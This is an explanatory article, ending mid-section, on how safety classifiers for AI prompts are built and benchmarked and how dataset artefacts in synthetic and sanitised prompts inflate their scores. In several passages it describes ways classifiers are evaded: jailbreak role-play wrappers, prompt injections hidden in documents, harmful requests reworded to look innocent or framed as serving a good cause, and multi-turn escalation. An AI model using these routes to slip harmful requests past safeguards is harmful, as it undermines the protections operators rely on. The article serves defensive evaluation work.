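# Testing safety classifiers on synthetic and real prompts: when benchmark scores reflect artefacts of the dataset

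## What a safety classifier does and what its benchmark score measures

A safety classifier is a model that labels a prompt as harmful or benign, so that the surrounding system can block it, flag it for review or let it through. Companies that offer AI assistants add these classifiers because training the main language model to refuse has not been enough. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) write in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that current training techniques do not make refusals robust.

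Developers compare classifiers on benchmarks, which are collections of labelled prompts. The score measures how closely a classifier's labels match the benchmark's. Many benchmark prompts come from a language model or a researcher's template rather than from users, or were edited before release. Any of these processes can leave traces in the text that reveal the label. A classifier that relies on such traces will do well on the benchmark but badly on prompts from real users.

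In a working system, the classifier usually scores each prompt as it arrives. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system refuses or sends the exchange to a slower, stricter check. Other classifiers read the main model's response, either once it is complete or piece by piece as the model generates it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a family of models that covers all three uses.

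A prompt labelled harmful does not always lead to a harmful response. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports on 41,944 prompt-response pairs from seven language models. At least 93% of the responses to prompts labelled malicious were safe, and only 8.5% of the prompts drew a harmful response from any of the seven models. So a classifier that scores 90% on harmful prompts has flagged 90% of the prompts that somebody labelled harmful, which does not mean it has prevented 90% of the harm.

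### Four kinds of classifier

The smallest safety classifiers are fine-tuned text classifiers. The developer takes a language encoder such as BERT or DeBERTa, typically with one to a few hundred million parameters, and trains it further on labelled examples to output a probability for each label. Examples include Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and the detectors that ProtectAI and Deepset offer against prompt injection, an attack that inserts an outsider's instructions into the text a model reads. OpenAI's moderation service and Google's Perspective API are older, related systems. According to *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025), they cover a fixed list of categories and were not designed for long conversational input.

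A guard model is a larger kind of classifier, a language model that a developer has fine-tuned to judge safety. It receives written instructions, a list of harm categories and the conversation, and it generates its verdict as text, such as "unsafe" and a category code. Meta built the first Llama Guard from Llama-2-7B, and Google's ShieldGemma models range from 2 to 27 billion parameters (*ExpGuard*, 2026). Editing the policy in the instructions is rarely enough to change how the model classifies, because the model also learns a policy from its training examples. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) states that fine-tuned guard models need fresh data and retraining whenever the policy or the domain changes.

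A probe does without a separate language model. As the protected model reads a prompt it computes a vector of numbers, its activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word), and a probe is a small classifier trained on those vectors. The simplest has one weight vector w and computes

score = (1/n) × (w·x_1 + w·x_2 + … + w·x_n)

where x_j is the activation vector at token j and n is the number of tokens. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no cost. Averaging has an obvious weakness, though: twenty harmful tokens among ten thousand harmless ones barely move the mean. Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, found that probes trained on short prompts failed to carry over to long ones, and they designed versions that take a maximum over tokens instead. Their findings fed into the probes that Google now runs in Gemini.

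Finally, a developer can instruct a general language model to judge the prompt and use a program to read the verdict from its answer. This needs no training, but the results depend heavily on the wording of the instruction. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tried four wordings with the same model on injections hidden in emails and other documents. With one wording, the model caught 11% of the attacks and flagged 1.4% of benign prompts; with another, it caught 93% and flagged 18.9%.

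Production systems often combine these kinds of classifier. The cascade that Kramár and colleagues describe uses the probe's result when its score is very low or very high, and calls a prompted language model only for scores in between. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from Anthropic, similarly uses a probe to select exchanges for a second classifier.

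### From counts to scores

Suppose a benchmark holds 500 harmful and 500 benign prompts, and a classifier produces these counts.

| | Harmful prompts | Benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 25 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 475 |

The detection rate, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags, here 400 of 500, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign prompts that it flags, 25 of 500, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, 400 of 425, or 94.1%. F1 combines precision and detection rate as 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate), which gives 86.5%. The formula does not include the 475 benign prompts that the classifier correctly left unflagged. Accuracy is the share of all prompts that are labelled correctly, 875 of 1,000, or 87.5%. Balanced accuracy is the average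 of the detection rate and the share of benign prompts left unflagged, which is also 87.5% here because the two groups are the same size.

AUC uses the classifier's scores before any threshold is applied. It is the share of harmful-benign prompt pairs in which the harmful prompt has the higher score, counting ties as half. Pairing every harmful prompt with every benign one gives 250,000 pairs. A classifier that outputs only yes or no produces many ties, and its AUC equals its balanced accuracy.

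Each of these numbers can make a classifier look better than it is. A classifier that ranks 1% of benign prompts above every harmful prompt, and the other 99% below, has an AUC of 0.99. But if its threshold is set to allow a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it catches no harmful prompts. A limit that strict is realistic. The systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++* had to refuse no more than 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. Its predecessor, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports a 0.38% increase in refusals on 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's Claude.ai.

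Compare the benchmark by Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, which ranks 14 open classifiers by detection rate on 79,331 prompts. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard comes first with 84.0%, at a precision of 68.8%. Put those two figures together with the 43,393 unsafe and 35,938 safe prompts in the test, and the winner flagged about 46% of the safe ones. (Precision also depends on the share of harmful prompts in the test, which in ordinary traffic is much smaller than half.)

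A single score also does not show which harmful prompts a classifier catches. Fomin ran one classifier of each kind over the same 105,000 prompts. In the results below, "harmful requests" are direct requests for restricted content, "jailbreaks" place such requests within role play or other framing to get round a refusal, and "indirect injections" are instructions hidden in documents.

| | Prompt Guard 2 (text classifier) | LlamaGuard (guard model) | Llama-3.1-8B as judge | Probe, threshold 0.9 |
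|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 36.7% | 97.4% | 85.8% | 64.7% |
| Jailbreaks caught | 48.5% | 28.9% | 60.0% | 59.5% |
| Indirect injections caught | 37.3% | 27.4% | 7.1% | 53.1% |
| Benign prompts flagged | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.7% |

Fomin trained the probe on the other datasets in the same collection but used the other classifiers ready-made, so the comparison is not quite fair. Still, LlamaGuard would rank first on a benchmark made up mostly of plain harmful requests and third on one made up mostly of injections, so the score depends on the prompts as well as the classifier.

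### Three ways that prompts can shift

A distribution of prompts is the kinds of prompts a stream contains and how often each occurs. A benchmark's distribution differs from that of the traffic to a bank's customer-service bot. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in P(X,Y), the joint distribution of inputs X and their labels Y. This definition is broad, and it helps to separate three cases because a bad result calls for a different response in each.

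The wording of prompts can change while the rule for labelling them stays the same. People type fragments, paste in whole documents, misspell words and switch languages, but a request for bomb-making instructions is harmful in any of these forms. Statisticians call this covariate shift, where the distribution of prompts, P(X), changes but the probability of a label given the prompt, P(Y|X), does not. The long prompts that the early Gemini probes failed on are an example.

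The share of harmful prompts, P(Y), can also change while the distribution of prompts within each class, P(X|Y), stays the same. This is called prior probability shift. At a fixed threshold, it changes the classifier's precision but not its detection rate or false-positive rate.

The rule for what counts as harmful can also change, so that the same prompt gets a different label. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this concept shift and considers it the hardest type of dataset shift, since no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in how labels relate to inputs.

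Safety benchmarks often disagree about what counts as unsafe, and Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for prompts on which policies differ. Strict mode counts these prompts as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe. The 8-billion-parameter model has an F1 of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode on the ToxicChat benchmark, but 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on Aegis. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* discloses that its headline average of 90.0 over seven English prompt benchmarks uses the better mode for each benchmark. Somebody running the model has to pick one mode, and either mode alone averages about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of a rival, PolyGuard.

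A benchmark's definition of unsafe and its share of unsafe prompts can also change together. Harsh and colleagues took most of their prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of web text with automatic toxicity scores, and counted a text as unsafe if its score exceeded 0.5. When they raised the cut-off to 0.7, the unsafe share of the whole benchmark fell from 54.7% to 24.4%. Qwen3Guard's precision fell from 68.8% to 33.8%, although its answers had not changed.

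### Artefacts and shortcuts

A rule that flags a single phrase, with no trained model, could produce the counts in the table. If the language model that wrote the 500 harmful test prompts tended to use a stock phrase such as "provide step-by-step instructions", 80% of them might contain it, compared with 5% of the 500 benign prompts. The rule would then flag 400 harmful prompts and 25 benign ones, for an accuracy of 87.5%. Someone who saw only that score would take the rule for a decent classifier.

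The same rule does worse on prompts from real users, fewer of whom write like that. If 10% of their harmful prompts and still 5% of their benign ones contain the phrase, the detection rate drops from 80% to 10%, the false-positive rate stays at 5%, and balanced accuracy is (10% + 95%)/2 = 52.5%, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. The drop comes only from the change in wording, not from the share of harmful prompts or the definition of harm.

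The phrase is a dataset artefact, a regularity that predicts the label because of how the dataset was made rather than what makes a prompt harmful. The rule is a shortcut, a decision rule that a classifier learns from an artefact and fails where the artefact is absent. The distinction matters because a dataset can be full of artefacts that a given classifier does not use. Real classifiers will seldom be as crude as the phrase rule. They mix sound evidence with shortcuts, and their score on the original benchmark does not show how much they rely on each.

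An artefact can be any feature that reveals which dataset a prompt came from, such as email formatting. In Fomin's collection, six datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, including a corpus of emails from the energy company Enron, so the source of these prompts predicts their label. A simple classifier using features of Llama's activations identified the correct dataset 96.6% of the time. When Fomin kept each dataset out of training before testing on it, the probe's AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.912.

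Guard models that read responses have a similar problem. Developers often collect training responses from models with safety training, which tend to refuse harmful prompts, so nearly all responses worded as refusals are labelled "unharmful". A guard model can then learn to treat the wording of a refusal as evidence that a response is harmless. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examines this shortcut in nine model variants from six families.

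### The precedent in natural-language inference

The concern that benchmark scores reflect artefacts of the dataset is older than safety classifiers. In natural-language inference, a standard test of language understanding in the 2010s, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis, each one sentence long, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. For the large SNLI and MultiNLI datasets, crowd workers saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, the task should be close to guesswork, and always giving the most common label scores about 34% on SNLI. The classifier scored 67% on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI.

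The workers often used "nobody" or "never" to write a contradiction, and replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal", to write something that followed. Length also helped to predict the label, because neutral hypotheses tended to be longer. Gururangan and colleagues then split the test set into examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got right (easy) and examples that it got wrong (hard). One of the best models of the time that read both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part, compared with 86.5% overall. The problem was the skewed distribution of the sample; they stressed that no individual example was wrong.

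Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. On six of them, their model did significantly better than always predicting the most common label. They also measured "give-away" words by computing how often sentences containing each word carry a given label.

Two years later, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped such cases from across machine learning under the name "shortcut learning". In its toy example, a network is trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars in the training data are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons are in the other two corners, so the network learns to classify by position. It does very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than chance when the positions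 change. In a medical example, a pneumonia detector did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on those from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, in part from a metal token visible on the scan, and to use that to predict pneumonia, because pneumonia rates differ between hospitals. A test set drawn from the same source as the training set cannot reveal this kind of rule, however large the test set is.

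Dataset artefacts are harder to isolate in safety prompts than in sentence pairs. With a sentence pair, an experimenter can delete the premise and know that any remaining accuracy did not come from inference between the two sentences. A prompt has no equivalent part to delete, because a word such as "explosive" sometimes reflects a habit of the dataset's author and sometimes is what makes the request dangerous.

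Similar artefacts appear when language models write the examples. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) describes an experiment in which three language models rewrote part of SNLI in place of the crowd workers. Classifiers given only the hypothesis reached 86% to 96% accuracy. The 67% reported in 2018 came from a weaker classifier that counted words, so the difference in accuracy does not measure how much worse machine-written text is. The paper also does not settle how much such artefacts harm models that are given the whole input.

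## How synthetic and sanitised prompts are made

Developers write harmful prompts, or have a language model write them, mainly because real ones are scarce. The ToxicChat benchmark consists of prompts that people typed into a public demo of the Vicuna chatbot. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, produced in partnership with NVIDIA, reports that roughly 7% of ToxicChat's test set is toxic. At that rate, a developer would have to label about 14,000 prompts to find 1,000 harmful ones, and very few of those would involve harms that people seldom ask about.

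Labelling is also slow. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) had three people answer three questions about each of 1,725 prompt-response pairs, which comes to more than 15,000 judgements for a fairly small test set. The annotators agreed only moderately on which prompts were harmful, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Real prompts are also private. People paste medical letters, source code and their colleagues' names into AI assistants, and a company cannot freely pass this material to annotators, let alone publish it. When Anthropic trained the classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers*, it collected harmless examples from outside contractors instead of using its users' conversations.

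Some prompts are dangerous to publish, whoever wrote them. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset could help someone produce harmful content, and planned to release it only to people who agreed to its terms. When Anthropic invited outsiders to attack its classifiers, it gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, chosen because the questions themselves revealed nothing dangerous.

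### Four documented pipelines

Four groups of developers have published enough detail to show how the process works.

WildGuardMix, from the Allen Institute for AI and two universities, has 86,759 training items and the 1,725 test pairs. GPT-4 wrote most of the prompts. Only 1,888 of the training items, about 2%, are prompts from people's conversations with chatbots.

IBM trained its Granite Guardian guard models on a mixture of human and synthetic data. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2025) describes 7,000 prompt-response pairs, each labelled by three people, and prompts that two of Mistral's Mixtral models generated "at scale".

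Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, present a benchmark of more than 100,000 items in eight domains, including social media, finance and law. The same benchmark also goes by the name GuardSet-X. (It is a different thing from PolyGuard, the guard model that competes with Qwen3Guard.)

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on synthetic data based on a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic withholds some details of the method for security reasons.

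### From a list of harms to a labelled prompt

Making a synthetic dataset starts with a list of harms. WildGuardMix has 13 types of harm under four headings: privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses. For POLY-GUARD, a software agent collected over 150 policy documents from platforms, regulators and professional bodies, and GPT-4o condensed them into more than 1,000 rules. The list determines which topics appear and how often. A harm that nobody listed will be missing, and a topic that appears only under forbidden content becomes a clue to the label. The proportions can also be lopsided. For example, 84,412 of POLY-GUARD's items concern social media.

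The developer then supplies seeds, which are narrower topics or example prompts for a language model to work from. For WildGuardMix, the researchers wrote specific topics by hand, such as body shaming under the type "stereotypes", and gave GPT-4 each topic with a definition and sometimes a few examples. Language models tend to copy their examples closely. One of POLY-GUARD's instructions, for generating requests that would break the EU's AI Act, contains a single example, in which the chief technology officer of an invented company introduces himself and asks for help with a social-scoring system. If a model copies this example too closely, many of its prompts will also begin with an executive introducing an invented company.

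Next the language model expands the seeds. For WildGuardMix, GPT-4 was instructed to write three diverse requests "that should be refused by a language model". The results reflect GPT-4's representation of a refusable request, which need not resemble what a person with bad intentions would type. Any pattern in the generator's writing, such as a common opening or a complete and polite sentence, will recur across thousands of prompts. This is harmless if the pattern is equally common in both classes, but the two classes usually come from different instructions, so the pattern may be more common in one of them.

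A generator with safety training may refuse to write the most harmful requests, leaving the dataset short of the prompts that are most important to test. Kang and colleagues mostly used models with little or no safety training to write their harmful prompts, and Anthropic used a "helpful-only" model, trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. Even such models sometimes refuse, and *Constitutional Classifiers* warns that stray refusals in the training data can make a classifier worse. One POLY-GUARD instruction forbids the generator to put "Sorry" or "I can't" in the prompt it writes. Without that rule, a refusal could end up in the dataset as a prompt labelled "unsafe", and the apology would reveal the label.

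Refusals can also shrink a dataset at a later stage. To turn POLY-GUARD's finance requests into conversations, Kang and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini answer them and discarded the refusals. They started with 7,060 requests, half of them malicious, and ended with 5,794 conversations. If o4-mini refused only malicious requests, more than a third of those were lost, presumably the most blatant ones.

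Many pipelines then add attack wrappers, such as role play or a false change of policy, that might get a harmful request past a classifier. For WildGuardMix, GPT-4 extracted such tactics from real conversations, and the pipeline applied two to seven of them at random to each prompt. Rao and colleagues did this to both benign and harmful prompts, producing 15,750 wrapped benign prompts and 15,778 wrapped harmful ones. Because these counts are nearly equal, the presence of a wrapper in this set is almost no help in predicting the label.

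The other pipelines are less balanced. Padhi and colleagues describe 24 rewriting strategies for making harmful prompts subtler, and POLY-GUARD appends its attack strings to unsafe prompts. A classifier can score well on such data by flagging anything with a wrapper. This is partly intended for Granite Guardian, because "jailbreaking" is one of the harms it is meant to detect. It becomes a fault when users put harmless requests inside role play, as novelists and game designers do.

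Labels often come from the instruction itself, so a prompt counts as harmful because the developer asked for a harmful one. When a second model checks the label, it adds its own bias. OpenAI's moderation service labelled the real prompts in WildGuardMix, so the "harmful" ones are those that an existing classifier could already recognise. For the test set, people assigned the labels by majority vote, then the researchers ran GPT-4 on the same items and reviewed those where it disagreed. This must have caught some human mistakes. But because there are only two possible labels, any correction changes the label to GPT-4's, and mistakes that GPT-4 shares with the annotators remain. GPT-4 was also one of the classifiers that Rao and colleagues then scored on that test set.

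Filtering out prompts that failed in some way can make the task easier than it is in practice. For training data, *Constitutional Classifiers* recommends checking that "benign" queries do not come close to the boundary between the classes, since their labels would be noisy. That is sensible for training, but in a test set the same filter would remove the prompts from chemistry students and crime writers that a working classifier is most likely to misclassify. In their last round of human labelling, Padhi and colleagues instead picked 1,000 examples on which their model's predictions were uncertain.

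Removing duplicates sounds straightforward, but the usual methods compare wording. Rao and colleagues broke each prompt into overlapping three-unit sequences and removed prompts that shared too many, with a threshold of 0.5. Suppose the units are words, and take these two prompts:

- Write a fake review for a hotel in Paris
- Write a fake review for a café in Rome

Each prompt contains seven three-word sequences. They share four, from "write a fake" to "review for a", and have ten distinct sequences between them. The overlap is 4/10 = 0.4, so both prompts stay. Many prompts made from the same template with two blanks can pass this check.

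Finally, people check a sample by hand. Rao and colleagues had people label 500 of the items that GPT-4 had labelled, and the majority vote matched GPT-4 on prompt harm in 92% of cases. Much of the quality control that Kang and colleagues describe for POLY-GUARD is in the wording of the instructions to the generator. Checking labels by hand is good for finding wrong labels but not artefacts like those in SNLI, because a reviewer who reads prompts one at a time has no reason to notice that the harmful ones share an opening.

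### Where the benign prompts come from

Artefacts depend on differences between the harmful and benign halves of a dataset, but the benign half gets less attention. Pipelines vary a good deal in how they produce it.

| | Harmful prompts | Benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | GPT-4, from a list of harms; some from human annotators and real users | GPT-4, asked for harmless requests that look harmful or touch on sensitive topics; many from human annotators, some from real users |
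| Granite Guardian, synthetic part | Mixtral, from a list of harms, then rewritten to be subtler | Mixtral, from ten types of harmless request that look harmful |
| POLY-GUARD, social media, workplaces and education | A model with little safety training, from a rule to break | A minimal rewrite of each harmful prompt |
| POLY-GUARD, finance and law | o4-mini, from a rule to break, then rewritten to hide the intention | o4-mini, from the same rule, with no rewrite |
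| Constitutional Classifiers | A helpful-only model, from the forbidden topics; automated attacks | A helpful-only model, from the permitted topics; harmless queries from contractors |

The ten types in the Granite Guardian row come from XSTest, a hand-written set of 250 safe prompts that sound unsafe and 200 that are unsafe. The types include homonyms ("kill a Python process"), figures of speech and questions about history. Rao and colleagues drew on the same ten types, and Padhi and colleagues modelled their instruction partly on the one for WildGuardMix. Two datasets from different organisations can therefore share artefacts. XSTest is also a popular benchmark, one of the three that Artificial Analysis averages into its headline score, so a guard model with this kind of training is tested partly on types of prompt it was trained on.

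POLY-GUARD's "detoxification prompting" is an attempt to remove differences in topic and wording between safe and unsafe prompts. A language model receives an unsafe prompt and instructions to make it safe with minimal changes. The rewrite must keep the sensitive subject but change the purpose to a protective one, such as awareness, defence, education or satire. The two prompts then share a topic and most of their words, so a classifier can no longer tell them apart by spotting the word "harassment".

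If thousands of prompts were labelled benign because rewriting gave them a protective purpose, words like "awareness", "prevent" and "report" will tend to indicate the benign class. Real users with harmless questions seldom explain that they mean well. A classifier that learned this cue would pass malicious requests framed as serving a good cause, and it might flag blunt but innocent ones.

In finance and law, a virtuous-sounding purpose is evidence that a request is malicious, whereas on the social media side of the same benchmark it is evidence that a request is safe. Kang and colleagues found the malicious requests from o4-mini too explicit, so they had each one rephrased to seem to serve a positive purpose, for instance by adding encouraging language or a remark about the good of society. They did not have the benign requests rephrased this way. Another possible cue comes from the instruction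 for the hard benign prompts in the general-regulation domain, which suggests including words such as "fraud", "suicide" and "extremist". These instructions are reason enough to measure how strongly the cues appear in the finished prompts.

When a dataset mixes prompts from different sources, the source can predict the label even if no prompt was rewritten. WildGuardMix contains 22,530 unique synthetic prompts from GPT-4 without attack wrappers, and 73% of them are harmful. It also contains 9,491 prompts that human annotators wrote for older datasets. Only 22% of those are harmful, because Rao and colleagues took 6,000 of them from a collection of ordinary requests for help. A rule that called every GPT-4 prompt harmful and every annotator's prompt benign would be right on 75% of these 32,021 prompts, compared with 58% for always answering "harmful". The rule uses only the prompt's source,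 which a classifier may be able to infer from style, much as Fomin's simple classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from.

For the classifier that blocks requests about chemical weapons, Anthropic's constitution lists cooking, cosmetics and school chemistry as content to treat as harmless. The list also includes plainly harmful requests that have nothing to do with chemistry, such as creating a phishing scam or hijacking a vehicle. Including these among the negatives is a useful precaution against shortcuts, because the classifier cannot succeed by blocking everything that sounds menacing. "Harmless" therefore has a narrow technical sense in this training data, and many of the same prompts would count as harmful in a general-purpose safety benchmark.

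### What "sanitised" can mean

A dataset can also consist of real prompts that have lost some of their character through editing. "Sanitised" can refer to at least three kinds of editing, which remove different things.

One way to sanitise prompts is to remove personal data, either by deleting names, addresses and account numbers or by replacing them with placeholders. This protects the people in the data, but some requests are harmful because of the personal detail. If the name is removed from a request for a private individual's home address, the reader can no longer tell whether the target is a neighbour, a public body or a character in a novel. Classifiers have to make this distinction. WildGuardMix, for example, includes a benign prompt that asks for the social security number of Captain Ahab, from *Moby-Dick*. Placeholders can also become an artefact if they are more common in one class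 than the other. Language models produce placeholders too, and POLY-GUARD instructs its generator to name an actual group rather than write "[Religious group]".

Softening harmful wording is a separate practice. A publisher may mask slurs or cut graphic passages, or a developer may have a model reword the whole request, as Kang and colleagues did in finance and law. The request stays harmful but loses the words that made the harm obvious. Detoxification in the POLY-GUARD sense changes the request itself, and therefore its label. Users who don't try to hide their intent would send a deployed classifier the blunt version, so a score on softened prompts can understate how much it catches. Softened prompts can still be realistic, though. In Anthropic's contest, rewording a harmful question until it looked innocent was one of the two main strategies behind the highest-scoring attacks.

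The third kind of editing corrects typing errors and removes earlier turns of the conversation, attached documents and the system prompt, which is the operator's standing instructions to the assistant. One of the real prompts that Rao and colleagues print is a programmer's question that starts in lower case and misspells "definition", while their examples of benign prompts from GPT-4 are single sentences without errors. Correcting the spelling of the real prompts removes an easy way to tell the two sources apart, but also a feature of the traffic that the classifier will have to handle.

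Lost context probably matters more than lost typing errors. Padhi and colleagues took their human-written prompts from conversations in a public Anthropic dataset and kept only the first turn of each. The people who attacked Anthropic's classifiers often started with innocuous questions and escalated over several turns, and a dataset of first turns cannot contain that pattern.

Synthetic and real prompts also differ greatly in length. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, Anthropic found an average input of 19,323 tokens, though some very long documents no doubt raise that average. One of POLY-GUARD's instructions caps prompts at 200 words, or perhaps 270 tokens, about a seventieth of the Claude.ai average. Some pipelines add context back artificially. Anthropic varied the system prompts in its training data and generated long and multi-turn attacks, and POLY-GUARD includes conversations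 in which the user's intention emerges gradually.

### The case for synthetic prompts

Synthetic prompts can cover harms for which a developer may have no real examples. POLY-GUARD has ten finance requests for every finance rule, five malicious and five benign, whether or not anyone has sent such a request to a chatbot. WildGuardMix's test prompts are spread across all 13 of its harm types. A random sample of ToxicChat's size would leave some of those types with few or no prompts, too few to estimate a detection rate reliably.

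Developers can also control synthetic data in ways that nobody can control real traffic. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can edit the constitution and generate fresh training data, as it did when it moved from a classifier for several kinds of weapon to one for chemical weapons. It can also decide which harmless topics sit close to the forbidden ones. The same control would let a developer put both classes through identical steps, as Rao and colleagues did with attack wrappers, so most of the artefacts in this section come from avoidable choices.

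Synthetic prompts don't expose users' private conversations, which removes the main legal and ethical obstacle to publishing them. They can still contain harmful requests or working jailbreak wrappers, so Rao and colleagues wanted terms of agreement even for a dataset with almost no real prompts.

There is good evidence that classifiers trained on such data can resist real attacks. During Anthropic's contest, people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a system whose classifiers had learned largely from synthetic prompts, and nobody found a single method that extracted detailed answers to all ten questions. However, that system also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic. Anthropic reduced refusals in later versions, partly by generating many more harmless synthetic examples and adjusting the thresholds. It took real traffic to show how often the system refused ordinary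 requests, and *Constitutional Classifiers* advises other developers to include such traffic in their evaluations.

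## Checking a dataset for templates, narrow vocabulary, duplicates and leaked labels

The way a dataset was made suggests which clues to look for, such as a stock opening or a placeholder in one class, but someone has to count them to find out whether they appear in the finished prompts. The checks in this section need only the prompts, their labels and, where the publisher supplies it, the source of each prompt. It is best to run them before scoring any classifier, because people are much less motivated to look for problems after seeing a good score.

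### Words that go with a label

The simplest clue is a word that appears mostly in one class. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, give a test for it. For each word, let n be the number of prompts that contain it and p̂ the share of those prompts that are harmful. Let p0 be the share to expect if the word had nothing to do with the label, which is 0.5 in a balanced dataset. Then

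z = (p̂ − p0) / √(p0 × (1 − p0) / n)

The denominator is how far p̂ would typically fall from p0 by chance. Suppose 200 prompts in a balanced dataset contain the word "tutorial" and 180 of them are harmful. Then p̂ is 0.9, the denominator is √(0.25/200), or about 0.035, and z is about 11.3.

A word has about a 1 in 740 chance of exceeding z = 3 by luck, so in a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a dozen or so would exceed it by luck alone. Gardner and colleagues therefore apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted risk of a false alarm (they use 1%) by the number of words tested. For 10,000 words, this raises the cut-off to about 4.75, and the z-score for "tutorial" is still far above it.

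In an unbalanced dataset, p0 should be the label's overall share. *CKBP v2* (2023) set p0 this way for a test set of common-sense statements, ignored words that occurred fewer than 20 times, and flagged 83 of 3,852 words. In the part of WildGuardMix where 73% of the prompts are harmful, a word that appears in 200 prompts, 180 of them harmful, would have a z of only 5.4.

A word can pass the cut-off even if the prompts containing it are split almost evenly between harmful and harmless. If 10,000 prompts contain a word and 53% of them are harmful, z is 6. If ten prompts contain another word and all ten are harmful, z is only 3.2, which is below the cut-off. Ranking words by their harmful share alone would put the second word first. In SNLI, the words with the highest z for the label "neutral" were "for" and "to", which a reader would be unlikely to notice. To test whether a model trained on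 SNLI had learned to associate such words with labels, Gardner and colleagues gave it one-word inputs, which they acknowledge are unnatural. On average, the model gave a class a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the 50 words with the highest z in that class than for the 50 with the lowest.

Collecting more prompts in the same way does not remove the correlation between a word and a label. Suppose a word is equally common in both classes, but a prompt writer who sees it in a benign draft discards the draft with probability r and starts again. Gardner and colleagues show that the harmful share among prompts with that word then settles at 1/(2 − r). If r is one half, the share settles at two thirds, and writing a million prompts instead of a thousand increases z without changing that share.

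In *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) ranked the words in WildGuard's training set by local mutual information, a related measure that also favours words that are both frequent and skewed towards one label. The five entries most strongly tied to the safe label were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". Safe prompts tended to be questions, and harmful ones tended to be commands such as "Write a blog post". They then measured the average share of a prompt's words that were tied to either label, in the training set and in six test sets. Three of the test sets are shown here; JailbreakBench is a benchmark of harmful requests and benign counterparts.

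| | Safe prompts: safe-linked words | Safe prompts: harm-linked words | Harmful prompts: safe-linked words | Harmful prompts: harm-linked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard training set | 33.0% | 16.5% | 9.6% | 34.4% |
| WildGuard test set | 17.5% | 27.6% | 10.6% | 34.7% |
| XSTest | 29.4% | 13.2% | 36.2% | 13.5% |
| JailbreakBench | 3.7% | 31.2% | 2.5% | 34.3% |

The wording of a prompt strongly predicts its label in WildGuard's training set, but barely does so in XSTest and JailbreakBench, where safe and harmful prompts are worded alike. WildGuard still caught 91.5% of the harmful prompts in XSTest. Most of those prompts must have looked safe judging by the training set's vocabulary, so WildGuard doesn't rely on vocabulary alone. On JailbreakBench, where safe prompts are worded like the harmful ones in the training set, nearly a third of the prompts WildGuard flagged were safe.

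A high z does not always mean that something is wrong with the dataset. Harmful requests do use harmful words, so we would expect "ransomware" to be more common in the harmful class. Gardner and colleagues argue that where the task is to understand language, no single word should predict the label. Their example is "amazing" in film reviews, which usually accompanies praise but can also be sarcastic. They accept that a system whose only purpose is to sort real reviews accurately should use the word. A safety classifier has a similar practical purpose, so the test for each flagged word is whether it would also predict harm in real traffic. "Ransomware" probably would, but a question mark probably would not, or not nearly as strongly.

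A word's association with attacks can be real and still cause false positives. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, examined the weights of a simple word-based model. The largest were for "and", "the" and "you", which look like artefacts. The next largest were for words that attackers really use, such as "disregard", "system" and "hidden". People who defend systems use these words too, and the model gave an injection probability of 0.85 to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking.

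The formula assumes that the n prompts are independent. If the 200 prompts with "tutorial" came from 20 templates with ten variants each, the evidence would be closer to 20 prompts than to 200, and z would be about 3.6. Near-duplicates should therefore be grouped before words are counted. It is best to run the test while the prompts are still being written. *Jamp* (2023), which presents a Japanese inference dataset, ran it during generation and changed the templates and vocabulary in response.

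### Classifiers that cannot judge content

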